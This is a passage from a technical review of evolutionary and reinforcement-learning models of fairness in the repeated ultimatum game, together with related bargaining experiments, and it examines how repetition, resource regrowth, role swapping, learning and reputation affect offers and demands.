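Rand and colleagues faced a similar problem in the one-shot game, where drift alone pulls average offers and demands towards 0.5. They argued that selection, rather than drift alone, favoured fairness because the most common strategy was fair as well as the average. The repeated game fails this test with 50 players per role and w = 1, because the most common state in the calculation above has always-low proposers at both values of δ.

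### Comparing repeated play with a single round

Patra and colleagues cite Mandal and colleagues' model as evidence that repeated play of a single mini-game promotes fairness. Testing this requires a one-shot control with the same population size, selection strength and mutation rate. Mandal and colleagues' one-shot stability result is for an infinite population, so we cannot infer from it how often a finite population would be fair.

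There are two natural ways to build the control. One keeps the four strategies and lets δ approach 0, so only the opening moves matter. But three of the four strategies open high, which gives high moves an advantage. The other has one high and one low strategy per role, with mutations equally likely in either direction. Its fairness rate without selection is 0.25.

The table compares the calculated fairness rates, again with 50 players per role and without simultaneous mutants.

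| Game | No selection | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One round, two strategies per role | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Four strategies per role, δ near 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Four strategies per role, δ = 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Four strategies per role, δ = 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

A short repeated game increases fairness compared with a single round played with the same four strategies. The rate of fairness rises from 0.42 to 0.51 as δ increases from near 0 to 0.3, although the baseline falls over the same range. The increase comes mainly from complier proposers, who leave responders worse off for making low demands. Complier proposers are also present at δ = 0.9, but there complier responders make low offers profitable, and fairness is lower than in the single round.

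The fairness rate is 0.22 at δ = 0.9 and 0.17 in the one-shot game with two strategies. But selection lowers each rate by about a third from its own baseline, so the rate in the long game may be higher only because a larger share of its strategies start with a high offer.

Population size strongly affects the fairness rate. In the one-shot game with two strategies per role and w = 1, the calculated rate is 0.37 with ten players per role and only 0.03 with 100. A small population can therefore be fair more often than by chance, even without repetition.

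A better experiment would use all eight deterministic reactive strategies in each role, including those that open low and then copy or oppose the partner. Swapping "high" and "low" for one role's moves leaves this set unchanged, so without selection each of the four combinations of offer and demand would be equally common in every round. The baseline would be 0.25 at every δ, and the game with δ near 0 would match the one-shot game with two strategies per role. Any difference in fairness between short and long games would have to come from selection. Neither Mandal and colleagues nor Patra and colleagues report such a run.

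## When the responder moves second, sees the offer, or shares a changing resource

In the repeated game studied so far, the responder sets each demand before seeing that round's offer, and the proposer learns the demand afterwards even if the offer was high. Neither is true of the ordinary ultimatum game. Mandal and colleagues list simultaneous moves as a limitation of their model and leave other orders of play to future work. They did not publish the scores and thresholds given here for second-moving responders and hidden demands, which are calculated from their payoffs.

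### A responder who reacts to the current offer

Suppose the proposer still reacts to the last demand, but the responder sees the current offer before setting a demand. A complier responder then demands 0.5 when the offer is 0.5 and 0.05 when the offer is 0.05, so it never refuses an offer. An always-high responder still refuses every low offer.

Among always-high, always-low and complier players, this changes the scores in only one pairing, that of an always-low proposer with a complier responder. The responder no longer rejects the first-round offer, so the proposer scores 0.95 instead of 0.95δ and the responder scores 0.05 instead of 0.05δ.

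Two compliers were protected from low offers only in short games, and only because the responder had to commit to an opening demand. With simultaneous moves, a low-offering mutant earned δ(1−l) against the residents' 1−h, so a small enough δ kept the mutant out. When the responder moves second, the mutant earns 1−l against the residents' 1−h. Since l is smaller than h, the mutant earns more at every δ, and the double-complier pair loses to the always-low pair however short the game is.

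A complier proposer and an always-high responder together still resist always-low mutants at every δ above 0. The responder ignores the offer, and the proposer still reacts to the last demand, so both mutants earn what they did with simultaneous moves.

However, drift can undermine this pair more easily than before. Complier responders still earn the same as always-high ones while all offers are high, but they now accept low offers immediately. Low offers therefore earn more than high ones once compliers exceed 53 per cent of responders, whatever δ is. With simultaneous moves, the threshold was 58 per cent at δ = 0.9, and at δ = 0.3 the population was safe even if every responder was a complier.

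The always-low pair is also no longer a strict equilibrium, which leaves none among the sixteen pairs. Against an always-low proposer, a complier responder now earns exactly what an always-low responder earns. This tie does little to promote fairness, because a population of complier responders gives proposers no reason to raise their offers.

Moving second does not by itself prevent a fair outcome. *A Folk Theorem for Repeated Sequential Games* (Wen, 2002) extends the folk theorem to games in which players move one after another within a round. It shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than their "effective minimax", a version of the minimax payoff for sequential games.

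### What an accepted high offer hides

Complier proposers react to the responder's demand, but in the ordinary game they can't infer that demand from an accepted high offer. If proposers see only acceptances and refusals, the four responder strategies behave in only two ways. Always-high and anti-complier responders refuse low offers, while always-low and complier responders accept everything. A proposer who starts high and has no reason to try a low offer treats both groups alike, so both earn 0.5 per round. A responder who lowers its demand therefore loses nothing at any δ, whereas it lost 0.45δ when demands were visible.

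A high demand regains some value if proposers occasionally test it. Suppose a proposer who is offering 0.5 tries 0.05 with probability ε in each round. If the responder accepts, the proposer offers 0.05 from then on, and if the responder refuses, the proposer goes back to 0.5 and may test again later. A responder who always refuses low offers scores h(1−ε). One who accepts them scores

[(1−ε)(1−δ)h + εl] / [1−δ(1−ε)].

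Subtracting the second score from the first gives the gain from a high demand:

ε[δ(1−ε)h − l] / [1−δ(1−ε)].

| How the proposer learns the demand | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees it every round | 0.135 | 0.405 | 0.446 |
| Tests in 10% of rounds | 0.012 | 0.187 | 0.363 |
| Tests in 1% of rounds | 0.001 | 0.036 | 0.221 |
| Never tests | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When tests are rare, the gain is positive if δ is above roughly l/h, or 0.1, the same condition that made a single refusal worthwhile for a far-sighted responder. But the size of the gain depends on how long the game is likely to last. If tests occur in 1 per cent of rounds, a game expected to last ten rounds will often end before the first test, so the responder gains less than a tenth of what it would from visible demands.

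Testing costs the proposer money when most responders refuse, so it is not obvious that testers would survive. The cheapest test is in the opening round. A proposer who starts with 0.05, stays there if the responder accepts and offers 0.5 for the rest of the game after a refusal scores 0.95 against an accepting responder and 0.5δ against a refusing one. If a share s of responders would accept, such a tester does better than an always-high proposer when

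s > 0.5(1−δ)/(0.95−0.5δ).

The threshold is 44 per cent at δ = 0.3 but 10 per cent at δ = 0.9, because a test loses one agreement, and that loss matters less in a longer game. Testers also earn at least as much as always-low proposers against every responder. Once testers spread, a responder who refuses low offers scores 0.5δ against them, and one who accepts scores 0.05. In a long game, the share of responders with low demands can therefore drift up to about a tenth before testers start to put them at a disadvantage.

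This tester is similar to the suspicious complier, a strategy missing from the four-strategy model that opens low and then copies. Testers do not solve the problem completely, because a responder who refuses only the first low offer does as well against them as one who refuses every low offer. Responders who refuse only once could become common by chance until proposers who test twice gained an advantage.

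Avrahami, Güth and colleagues (2013) studied bargaining with visible demands in *Learning (not) to yield*. In their experiment, 128 students played 100 rounds of a simultaneous-move game over 10 points. Roles stayed fixed, but partners changed at random within groups of four proposers and four responders. After each round, the proposer saw the responder's demand, which was the lowest amount the responder would have accepted. Offers averaged 4.97 points and demands 4.79, and play converged on equal splits except in a short phase at the end. Avrahami and colleagues suggest that responders may regret revealing that they would accept less, because proposers who know this will offer less. Lower offers are also the penalty that keeps demands high against a complier proposer. Proposers in every group saw the demands, so the experiment doesn't measure how much visibility contributed. The participants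 had also all taken part in ultimatum experiments before.

### Refusals that restore a resource

In the games discussed so far, refusing a low offer helps the responder only if the proposer reacts to the refusal. In some other games, the refusal itself improves the responder's prospects.

*Evolution of Fairness in the Not Quite Ultimatum Game* (2014) describes a simple case. An acceptance ends the game, and after a refusal the players continue in the same roles with probability r. Each new offer and demand varies at random around the player's usual level, so the responder may receive a better offer even if the proposer has learned nothing.

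Suppose a proposer offers 0.5 a fifth of the time and 0.05 otherwise, whatever the responder does. A responder who accepts everything expects to earn 0.14. One who waits for 0.5 expects 0.1/(1−0.8r), which is 0.36 when r is 0.9. Waiting is better than accepting everything whenever r is above about 0.36. In the ordinary repeated game, refusing this proposer's offers would only lower the responder's payoff, because the later offers would come anyway.

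In the July 2026 model of Patra and colleagues, refusals have a different benefit because they give a renewable resource a chance to recover. The proposer owns the resource and needs the responder's skill to harvest it. In each round they bargain over one harvest. If they agree, they take it and reduce the stock.

The model starts from logistic growth, in which the growth rate falls as the stock approaches the maximum the environment can support. Patra and colleagues simplify the stock to two states, abundant and depleted. A harvest is worth 1 in the abundant state and n in the depleted state, where n is between 0 and 1. They study two growth regimes, which differ only in what happens after an agreement in the depleted state.

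| This round | Next state with fast regrowth | Next state with slow regrowth |
|---|---|---|
| Abundant, agreement | depleted | depleted |
| Abundant, refusal | abundant | abundant |
| Depleted, agreement | abundant | depleted |
| Depleted, refusal | abundant | abundant |

A depleted stock that regrows quickly recovers even while the players harvest it, but one that regrows slowly recovers only if they stop harvesting for a round.

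Players know the state of the resource and can use a different reactive rule in each state. A proposer might copy the last demand when the resource is abundant and always offer little when it is depleted. With four rules to choose from in each of the two states, each role has sixteen strategies, which gives 256 possible population states. The proposer moves first in each round.

Patra and colleagues use the same amounts, mutation process and mutation rate as in the simultaneous game, with a selection strength of 0.5. Populations range from 10 to 100 players per role, and δ ranges from 0.1 to 0.99. Every game begins with a depleted resource. Every run begins with players who are always low in both states and lasts 100,000 steps.

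With fast regrowth, fairness stays high and changes little with δ or population size, and refusals are less common. With slow regrowth, chance hides most of the effect of δ in small populations. In large ones, refusals become more frequent as δ rises, peak at intermediate values and then decline slightly, while fairness does the opposite. The share of time the resource spends in the abundant state rises with δ throughout.

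For slow regrowth, Patra and colleagues group the 256 population states by the moves players settle into, using 100 players per role and δ = 0.99. Refusals dominate when the resource is depleted. In one prominent pattern, players refuse until the resource recovers, split a full harvest equally, and then refuse again. Patra and colleagues report that this pattern "attains quartile frequency", apparently meaning about a quarter.

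Selection seems to favour the pattern. Only 12 of the 256 strategy pairs lead to it, so without selection it would make up about 5 per cent of the total.

It is unclear which order of moves the simulations used. In the text and in a worked example, the responder reacts to the current offer. But the formula in the appendix makes the responder's move depend on the previous round's offer, which amounts to simultaneous play. The order barely affects the baseline for this pattern, since 16 pairs would lead to it under the formula. It could affect the other results, because complier responders are far easier to exploit when they react to the current offer.

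### What regrowth adds to repetition

Holding the split fixed separates the effect of the resource from the effect of reciprocity. If the two players divide every harvest in the same proportions whatever either of them does, any benefit from a refusal must come from the resource.

With slow regrowth, players who agree in every round share n each time. If they skip one harvest in the depleted state, they lose n now and gain 1−n in the next round. The refusal raises both players' incomes when δ(1−n) exceeds n, or

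n < δ/(1+δ).

At δ = 0.3, a depleted harvest must be worth less than 23 per cent of a full one for this to hold. At δ = 0.9 the limit is 47 per cent, and it approaches one half as δ approaches 1. Longer games therefore make refusals worthwhile for a wider range of resources, which may partly explain why refusals increase with δ in large populations.

The condition does not depend on how the players divide the harvest. Even if the proposer takes 95 per cent of every accepted harvest, both players gain from the pause. Patra and colleagues call these refusals spiteful, but when n is below the limit, they resemble leaving a field fallow, and both players end up with more. Patra and colleagues do not report the value of n in their simulations, so it is unclear whether n was below the limit.

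With fast regrowth, refusing has no such benefit. In the depleted state, the resource recovers anyway, so refusing only wastes a harvest. In the abundant state, refusing saves the full harvest for the next round, which only delays the same sequence of payoffs. Refusing can therefore help only if it leads to better offers later.

Patra and colleagues argue instead that fairness is high under fast regrowth because players mostly meet in the abundant state. The game is then effectively a single repeated mini-game, where repetition is already known to promote fairness. This explanation doesn't fit their rules well, because a pair that agrees in every round alternates between the two states and spends a share δ/(1+δ) of its time in the abundant one, which is always less than half. Only refusals in the abundant state can raise that share.

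This explanation does not account for another difference between the two models' results. In the simultaneous game with a fixed sum and the same selection strength, fairness fell as populations grew and as δ rose. If fast regrowth reduced the new model to that game, fairness should fall here too, but it hardly changes.

Under slow regrowth, a lower fairness rate may reflect more refusals rather than more unequal splits. A pair that alternates between refusals and equal splits scores just under one half at δ = 0.99, even though the two players share every harvest equally. A pair that shares small harvests equally forever scores 1, although it never lets the resource recover. The time spent in the abundant state is not an independent check, because with slow regrowth it always equals δ times the refusal rate.

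Because the resource regrows, refusing can raise a responder's score even when proposers ignore demands. Suppose a proposer always offers half of a full harvest and 5 per cent of a depleted one, and n is 0.5. At δ = 0.9, a responder who refuses in the depleted state scores 0.237, while one who accepts everything scores 0.025. Reciprocity is still needed in the abundant state to stop the proposer from offering 5 per cent of the full harvest too.

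Patra and colleagues do not report two sets of simulations that would measure the separate effects of repetition and regrowth. Setting n to 1 would make both states equally valuable, leaving only the effect of repetition. Limiting proposers to always-high and always-low rules within each state would stop them from reacting to demands, leaving only the effect of regrowth.

### When partners swap roles

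A refusal can also benefit the responder by changing who makes the next offer. In *Adaptive role switching promotes fairness in networked ultimatum game*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2013) simulated 1,000 players on a network in which a few players have many neighbours and most have few. Each pair of neighbours played one round at a time, with offers and demands between 0 and 1. The proposer kept the role with probability γ after an agreement, and the responder took it over with the same probability after a refusal.

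| Chance γ that the outcome decides the next proposer's role | Average offer | Average demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (roles are random) | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 1 | near an equal split | near an equal split |

All three cases used the same kind of network, so the rule for assigning roles explains the difference. Random roles produced the lowest offers, and offers rose only when a refusal made the proposer lose the role. Mandal and colleagues nevertheless cite this work as evidence that randomly alternating roles reduces unfairness.

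The same rule would work between two fixed partners. Suppose γ is 1 and the proposer always offers x, which the responder accepts. A responder who accepts earns x in every round. One who refuses earns nothing in this round but becomes the proposer and earns 1−x in every later round. Refusing earns more when δ(1−x) exceeds x, so the smallest offer that a far-sighted responder will accept is δ/(1+δ). This is 0.23 at δ = 0.3 and 0.47 at δ = 0.9, and it approaches 0.5, an equal split, as the game gets longer.

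Neither player needs to react to the other's past offers, since losing the role is punishment enough. But a willingness to accept less would still go unnoticed while all offers are high, so demands could drift downwards as they do elsewhere. Wu and colleagues also let players copy successful neighbours after every round, so a strategy rarely faces the same opposing strategy for long. Their results are therefore better evidence for the effect of the role rule than for that of long relationships.

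In most models where players swap roles, the swap doesn't depend on what happened earlier. Li, Gao and colleagues (2013) write in *Degree-based assignation of roles in ultimatum games on scale-free networks* that earlier network studies mostly either assigned roles at random or had each pair play twice, once in each role.

When players take turns proposing, unfair offers matter less because each player eventually benefits from them. If both players always offer 0.05 and accept everything, the first proposer scores 0.52 and the other scores 0.48 at δ = 0.9. Going first matters much more in a short game, with scores of 0.74 and 0.26 at δ = 0.3.

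Taking turns also lets players repay generous offers, but copying the partner's last offer isn't enough to sustain equal splits without some threat of refusal. A proposer who raises an offer from 0.05 to 0.5 gives up 0.45 now and, if the partner copies the offer, gains 0.45 a round later, which is worth only 0.45δ. Reciprocity works more easily in cooperation games, because the recipient usually gains more from help than the giver loses. Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, found that mutual cooperation still evolves under a wide range of conditions when players take turns.

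Playing both roles may even make people less demanding. *Equal status in Ultimatum Games promotes rational sharing* reports an experiment on a network in which everyone was proposer and responder at the same time. Responders kept their demands low throughout, and proposers adjusted their offers to what their neighbours would accept. These results contradict several evolutionary models that predicted dual roles and a fixed network would produce the high offers and frequent refusals seen in ordinary experiments.

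In *Being in Someone Else's Shoes*, Maggioni and Rossignoli (2022) had 1,008 Italian adults play once in each role, with different partners and no results until the end. People who proposed second offered 0.17 points more, out of 10, than those who proposed first. People who responded second demanded 0.32 points less than those who responded first. The share of failed bargains fell from 47 to 41 per cent, although the evidence for this drop and for the higher offers is fairly weak. Nobody could reward or punish a partner later, so expectations of future play cannot explain the changes. Maggioni and Rossignoli attribute them to greater awareness of the other player's position. An experiment in which fixed partners swap roles would therefore need a comparison group that swaps roles with strangers, or researchers could mistake this effect for a result of repetition.

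## Models in which players adjust or learn

In the models discussed so far, each player keeps the same rule for the whole game, and selection makes some rules more common than others. In other models, players change their behaviour with experience or act on what they hear about a partner. Several of these models produce fair offers. In some of them, however, no player takes later rounds into account, so the prospect of future interaction cannot explain the fair offers.

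### Offers that follow the last answer

Almeida, da Silva and Martinez (2014), in *Strategies generalization and payoff fluctuation optimization in the iterated ultimatum game*, compared players without memory to players whose offers depend on the last decision. The responder accepts with either a fixed probability or one that depends on the offer. When players have no memory, a refusal cannot change later offers, so the responder only loses by refusing, however long the game lasts.

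*Randomness and Arbitrary Coordination in the Reactive Ultimatum Game* (Da Silva, Valverde and Lamb, 2015) describes how one-step memory works. The proposer raises the offer by a small step ε after a refusal and lowers it by ε after an acceptance. If the probability of acceptance, p, is fixed, the offer changes by ε(1−2p) per round on average. This average change is upward when p is below one half and downward when p is above it, and the rule does not move the offer towards an equal split.

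The responder can still gain by refusing. If the first offer is O₀ and t more rounds follow, the responder's expected total is

pO₀(t+1) + p(1−2p)ε·t(t+1)/2,

which is largest at p = 1/4 + O₀/(2tε), or at p = 1 if that number is above 1. The formula holds as long as offers stay clear of 0 and 1.

If the first offer is 0.25 and the step is 0.01, a responder with ten more rounds to come does best to accept every offer. With 50 more rounds, the best choice is to accept half of the offers, and with 100 more, three in eight. Over the 101 rounds in the last case, accepting three in eight earns about 14.2, while accepting everything earns only 3.25 before the offers reach zero.

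Later rounds therefore make refusals worthwhile here, as they do for a far-sighted responder. But p is fixed in this model and does not adjust towards its best value. The calculation gives the income a responder could earn by refusing, but does not show whether any responder would learn to refuse.

### Where the equal split comes from

Da Silva and colleagues then let the chance of acceptance equal the offer, so that the responder accepts 0.3 with probability 0.3. If O is the average offer, the next average offer is

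O + ε(1−O) − εO = (1−2ε)O + ε.

This leaves O unchanged only at one half. Subtracting one half from both sides shows that the distance from one half shrinks by the factor 1−2ε every round, so after t rounds the average offer is

1/2 + (1−2ε)ᵗ(O₀ − 1/2).

The starting offer eventually stops mattering, but this can take many rounds. With a step of 0.01, a proposer who starts at 0.05 offers 0.13 on average after ten rounds and 0.44 after a hundred.

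Da Silva and colleagues treat this reaction as essential to the fifty-fifty split. But the algebra shows only that the offer settles at whatever amount the responder accepts half the time, because the proposer's rule raises the offer when the responder accepts less often than that and lowers it when the responder accepts more often. That amount is 0.5 only because of how the responder is assumed to behave.

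Suppose instead that the chance of acceptance is twice the offer, up to a maximum of 1. Any offer above one half then succeeds and the proposer lowers it. Below one half, the next average offer is

O + ε(1−2O) − 2εO = (1−4ε)O + ε,

which leaves O unchanged at one quarter. The proposer follows the same rule as before and ends up offering half as much.

The table compares this with a third responder, who accepts only offers of at least 0.3. Incomes are averages per round for a very small step.

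| Responder's chance of accepting an offer O | Offers settle at | Proposer earns there | Most profitable fixed offer | Proposer would earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2O, up to 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 below 0.3, 1 from 0.3 up | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The rule ignores both present and future payoffs. A proposer facing the second responder could earn more by offering 0.5 every time, and one facing the third wastes every second round on an offer that fails. Even in the fair case, half of all offers fail, so each player averages about a quarter of the sum. The proposer would behave the same way if the next round were certain to be the last.

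The size of the steps also matters. If the proposer raised the offer by 2ε after a refusal but lowered it by only ε after an acceptance, offers to the first responder would settle at two thirds. According to Nowak and colleagues, about half of real responders refuse offers under 30 per cent. With such responders, a proposer who adjusted in equal steps would probably hover around 0.3, which is below one half and less than people actually offer.

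### Adjusting to several neighbours, and copying them

A proposer who makes the same offer to several people needs a rule for what to do when some accept and others reject it. Da Silva and colleagues compared four such rules and found that, with four neighbours, offers settle at very different levels depending on the rule.

| The proposer lowers the offer if | Offers settle near |
|---|---|
| at least one neighbour accepts | 0.16 |
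| at least two accept | 0.39 |
| at least three accept | 0.61 |
| all four accept | 0.84 |

None of these proposers ends up offering one half, although each neighbour still accepts with a probability equal to the offer. When a quarter of the population follows each rule, the average offer returns to one half, whatever the number of neighbours. This follows from symmetry, although Da Silva and colleagues call it surprising. The first and last rules mirror each other, with acceptances and refusals exchanged, and so do the two in the middle. Other mixtures also give one half if mirrored rules are equally common, but most unbalanced mixtures do not.

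Da Silva, Valverde and Lamb (2019) added imitation to their earlier model in *A Reactive-Darwinian Model for the Ultimatum Game*. Players sit on a square grid, and each makes offers to four neighbours and accepts or rejects theirs. Each player starts with a greedy, moderate or conservative rule, which lowers the offer after one, two or four acceptances respectively. After each round, every player picks a neighbour at random and copies that neighbour's rule if the neighbour earned more in that round. Pairs of neighbours then swap places with a fixed probability, which sets how mobile the population is.

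The greedy rule always died out. The conservative rule took over when players rarely moved, and the moderate rule took over when the probability of swapping was above about 0.26. Offers settled at about 0.72 in the least mobile populations and closer to one half in the more mobile ones, so keeping the same neighbours for longer made offers more generous but splits less equal.

Here too, the result depends largely on how responders are assumed to behave. Responders refuse any offer smaller than the share they would keep for themselves as proposers. If everyone offers the same amount and that amount is below one half, every offer fails. Low offers therefore cannot last, whether or not the players will meet again. Payoffs do affect copying, but only those from the round just played.

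### Two players who learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a player estimates the value of each action and revises those estimates after every round. *Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies Q-learning, a common version, to two players who play repeatedly and take turns as proposer.

The proposer offers 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and the responder demands one of the same three amounts. Before choosing, both know the offer and the demand of the previous round, which gives nine possible states. For each role, a player has a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of every action a in every state s. The player picks a random action 1 per cent of the time and otherwise picks the one with the highest estimate. After earning π and reaching the next state s′, the player revises the estimate:

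Q(s, a) ← (1−α)Q(s, a) + α[π + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

The learning rate α sets how strongly one round's result changes the estimate, so a player with a high α soon forgets earlier experience. The discount factor γ sets how much the best estimate for the next state counts in that update. If γ is 0, the player considers only the current payoff.

Zheng and colleagues let each pair play for 100 million rounds before measuring the results, and averaged over 100 pairs. Fair offers and demands came close to 100 per cent when α was small and γ was large. Elsewhere low offers and low demands mostly won. Four combinations show the pattern:

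| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | mostly equal splits, with some pairs at the low offer and low demand | low offers and low demands |
| α = 0.9 | unstable play, in which high offers often meet low demands | responders accept anything, and proposers choose almost at random |

Learning has two phases. In roughly the first 60,000 rounds, the players drop the combinations of offer and demand that fail to produce a deal. They drop demands of 0.8 first, and once those are rare, proposers have no reason to offer 0.8. Three combinations remain: an offer and demand of 0.5, an offer and demand of 0.3, and an offer of 0.5 with a demand of 0.3.

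A responder who receives 0.5 earns the same whether the demand is 0.3 or 0.5, so repeated success reinforces whichever demand the responder is already making. If that demand is 0.3, the proposer discovers that 0.3 is enough. The responder then has a reason to demand 0.5, because higher offers in later rounds may make up for the loss from rejecting 0.3. Some proposers then raise their offer, and the pair settles on equal splits. Others do not, and the responder goes back to accepting 0.3.

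Once a pair settles on low offers or equal splits, it tends to stay there. With α at 0.1, γ at 0.9 and fixed roles, a proposer whose low offers always succeed values them at 0.7/(1−0.9) = 7, against 5 for equal splits. One refusal lowers the value of low offers only to 6.75. It would take 16 refusals in the same state, with no success in between, to bring it below 5. Zheng and colleagues derive the condition for a single refusal to be enough, α > 0.2/(0.7−0.5γ), which means a learning rate above 0.8 when γ is 0.9.

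Future payoffs matter in this model. A far-sighted responder's condition for refusing a low offer is δ ≥ l/h. If γ replaces δ, γ must be at least 0.6, which fits the simulations well. Zheng and colleagues found equal numbers of fair and low outcomes at γ = 0.6 and α = 0.12. When they held γ at 0.9 and raised the low amount l, fair and low outcomes became about equally common at l = 0.45, where l/h is also 0.9. The condition leaves out the learning rate, so it cannot explain why forgetful players fail.

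Neither random nor fixed roles changed the results much. In a ring of 50 players who each had separate tables for their two neighbours, more than 80 per cent of choices were fair in the long run.

### The discount factor and the chance of another round

The continuation probability δ and the discount factor γ can take the same place in a formula for expected payoffs, but δ is a property of the game, while γ describes how much a player values future payoffs.

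Zheng and colleagues varied γ but had every pair play the full 100 million rounds, so the chance of another round was always practically 1. Despite the long relationship, players with γ = 0.1 ended with low offers because they gave later rounds almost no weight.

With δ = 0.9, a pair plays ten rounds on average. That is too few for two players with γ = 0.9 who start from random estimates to learn anything, since the first phase alone takes tens of thousands of rounds. Players could bring what they had learned from earlier partners, but Zheng and colleagues did not simulate that.

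The reactive strategies that Mandal and colleagues studied do not need γ because their players never estimate the future, and δ affects them only through the total payoffs on which selection acts. The fair outcomes for large γ do not contradict the finding that two compliers lose their protection in long games, because a complier must lower its demand after a low offer, whereas a learner can find out that not lowering it earns more.

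### What the proposer has to see

Both players in the Q-learning model know the last demand, even after a high offer. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) removes this information from the proposer's state, which contains only the proposer's own last offer. The roles are fixed, and the amounts, learning rate and discount factor are the same as before.

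When players care only about payoffs and the demand is visible, about 85 per cent of offers and demands are fair. Both players end up at the low amount when the demand is hidden, even though they are just as patient and play just as long.

A likely reason is that a refused low offer and an accepted one now lead to the same state, so the proposer cannot learn to offer 0.5 right after a refusal. Refusals can still lower the estimated value of low offers, but only slowly, and the responder gets nothing in the meantime. The earlier problem, that accepted offers hide the responder's demand, therefore returns among learners in a more severe form.

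Most of that work concerns a second motive, an extra reward that players get whenever both earn the same. Zhang and colleagues vary its weight against money. When both players have this motive and see the last demand, nearly all offers are fair, up from 85 per cent. Responders react less predictably. At intermediate weights, many lower their demands, since proposers offer 0.5 anyway and a low demand means the deal still goes through if a proposer offers less by mistake. At the highest weights, even a refusal brings the extra reward, because both players then earn zero.

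The extra reward can also make up for the missing information. When the proposer sees only past offers, future payoffs alone do not restore equal splits, but a strong enough preference for equality in the responder alone does.

In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) describe another follow-up, a 2025 model by B. Wu, Shen and co-authors. Its players sit on a grid and learn whether to raise, lower or keep their current offer and demand. They became fairer than players who imitate their neighbours, and did best when they valued both past experience and future rewards. Zheng and colleagues warn that other learning rules may produce the same patterns, and that the core principles still lack direct experimental tests. The number of rounds also makes a literal reading difficult, since two people would not bargain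 60,000 times before they stopped making offers that fail.

### Learning from other people's deals

Reputation can protect fair demands even if the same two players never meet again. In the two-offer version of the reputation model by Nowak and colleagues, proposers who normally offer h reduce their offers by an average of a to responders with low demands, because they may have heard about those demands. A responder who lowers the demand therefore loses a, which breaks the tie that undermines fairness in the one-shot game. A complier proposer breaks the same tie by reducing that responder's payoff by δ(h−l).

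Any positive a breaks the tie, and a larger a protects fair players more. When a population mixes fair players with players who offer and demand little, the low-offer players take over only if their initial share is above 1−h+a. With h = 0.5, this threshold is 50 per cent without any information and 60 per cent when a is 0.1. It approaches 95 per cent as a nears 0.45, the maximum it reaches when proposers know every responder's demand.

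Nowak and colleagues also simulated the full game with 100 players, each playing about 50 rounds in each role per generation. A fraction w of the population hears about each accepted deal. A proposer offers the smaller of their usual amount and the lowest amount they know the responder has accepted. One time in ten, the proposer offers up to 0.1 less than usual. Without information, offers and demands fell close to zero. As w increased, both approached one half, with demands slightly below offers.

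The occasional lower offers are essential, because a responder who has only ever received 0.5 has no record of accepting less. They are also hard to refuse. If the usual offer is 0.5, a responder who accepts 0.45 gains 0.45 now but loses 0.05 in each later encounter with an informed proposer. Refusing is worthwhile only if the responder expects more than nine such encounters. With 25 rounds left as responder, that would require more than 36 per cent of the population to be informed. An offer of 0.05 is much easier to refuse, because a single later encounter with an informed proposer would make up for the loss several times over.

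Future payoffs therefore matter here too, but they come from other people. A responder who changes partner every round gets no protection from reactions within a pair, but may keep all the protection that reputation gives. Two players who bargain only with each other, unseen by anyone else, can be protected by each other's reactions but not by reputation. A concession also has more lasting effects under reputation. A complier proposer returns to high offers as soon as the responder demands 0.5 again, whereas in the simulations by Nowak and colleagues a single accepted low offer stays on the responder's record.

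The equal split again depends on a limit set in advance. Nowak and colleagues allow only strategies whose offer and demand add up to 1 or less, reasoning that players should not demand more as responders than they keep as proposers. Without that limit, they note, a proposer who knew the responder's exact demand would have to meet it. The responder would in effect make the offer, and proposers would evolve to give away almost the whole sum.

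## Experiments in which people bargain repeatedly with the same partner

Experimenters who repeat the ultimatum game usually give participants a new partner each round. This prevents reputations from forming within a pair, but it also removes the situation that the shadow-of-the-future argument is about. In their 2010 working paper, Avrahami and colleagues knew of only one ultimatum experiment with fixed partners, and when they published the study in 2013, they still described such experiments as relatively few.

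### More conflict or more fairness?

Tilman Slembeck's *Reputations and Fairness in Bargaining* (1999) had people play repeatedly against the same opponent, and may have been the only such experiment by 2010. On average, participants behaved more competitively than people do when partners change, and they failed to reach agreement more often. Some pairs included the "fair" players known from earlier experiments, but a significant number of participants were "tough". Slembeck concludes that the fairness seen in earlier experiments depends on changing partners.

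The 2026 modelling papers use the experiment to support almost the opposite conclusion. Patra and colleagues cite Slembeck as showing that repeated play with the same opponent can promote fair behaviour. Mandal and colleagues say the same of a fixed-opponent experiment, apparently Slembeck's, and attribute the fair behaviour to tough responders.

Both readings could be right if tough responders made proposers raise their offers by enough. Suppose responders who change partners accept 85 per cent of offers, and the accepted offers average 0.40. They then earn 0.34 per round. If the acceptance rate falls to 70 per cent with a fixed partner, accepted offers must average about 0.49, nearly an equal split, for responders to earn the same amount. Slembeck summarises the results as more competition and more conflict, which does not suggest a general move towards equal splits. Failed bargains also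 lower the fairness rate that Mandal and colleagues use.

The result better supports the narrower claim that some people will let a bargain fail when they expect to meet the same person again. Either the proposer or the responder can cause the extra failures. According to Avrahami and colleagues, proposers in such games may start with very small offers and responders may refuse anything less than half, each hoping that the other will give in. Two patient, far-sighted players can also end up in this contest.

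Mandal and colleagues compare Slembeck's tough players to the always-high responder in their model. But they describe the tough responders as refusing many fair offers to get a large share, whereas an always-high responder accepts every equal split. A closer counterpart is the responder who holds out for 0.8 against a proposer who copies demands. If their description of the behaviour is correct, repetition can encourage people to demand more than a fair share.

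### Teaching the proposer, or disliking the offer

People refuse low offers even from strangers, so someone who refuses an offer from a fixed partner may not be trying to improve later offers. *The Covered Response Ultimatum Game* (Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir, 1999) separated refusals meant to improve later offers from other refusals by controlling whether proposers learned about them.

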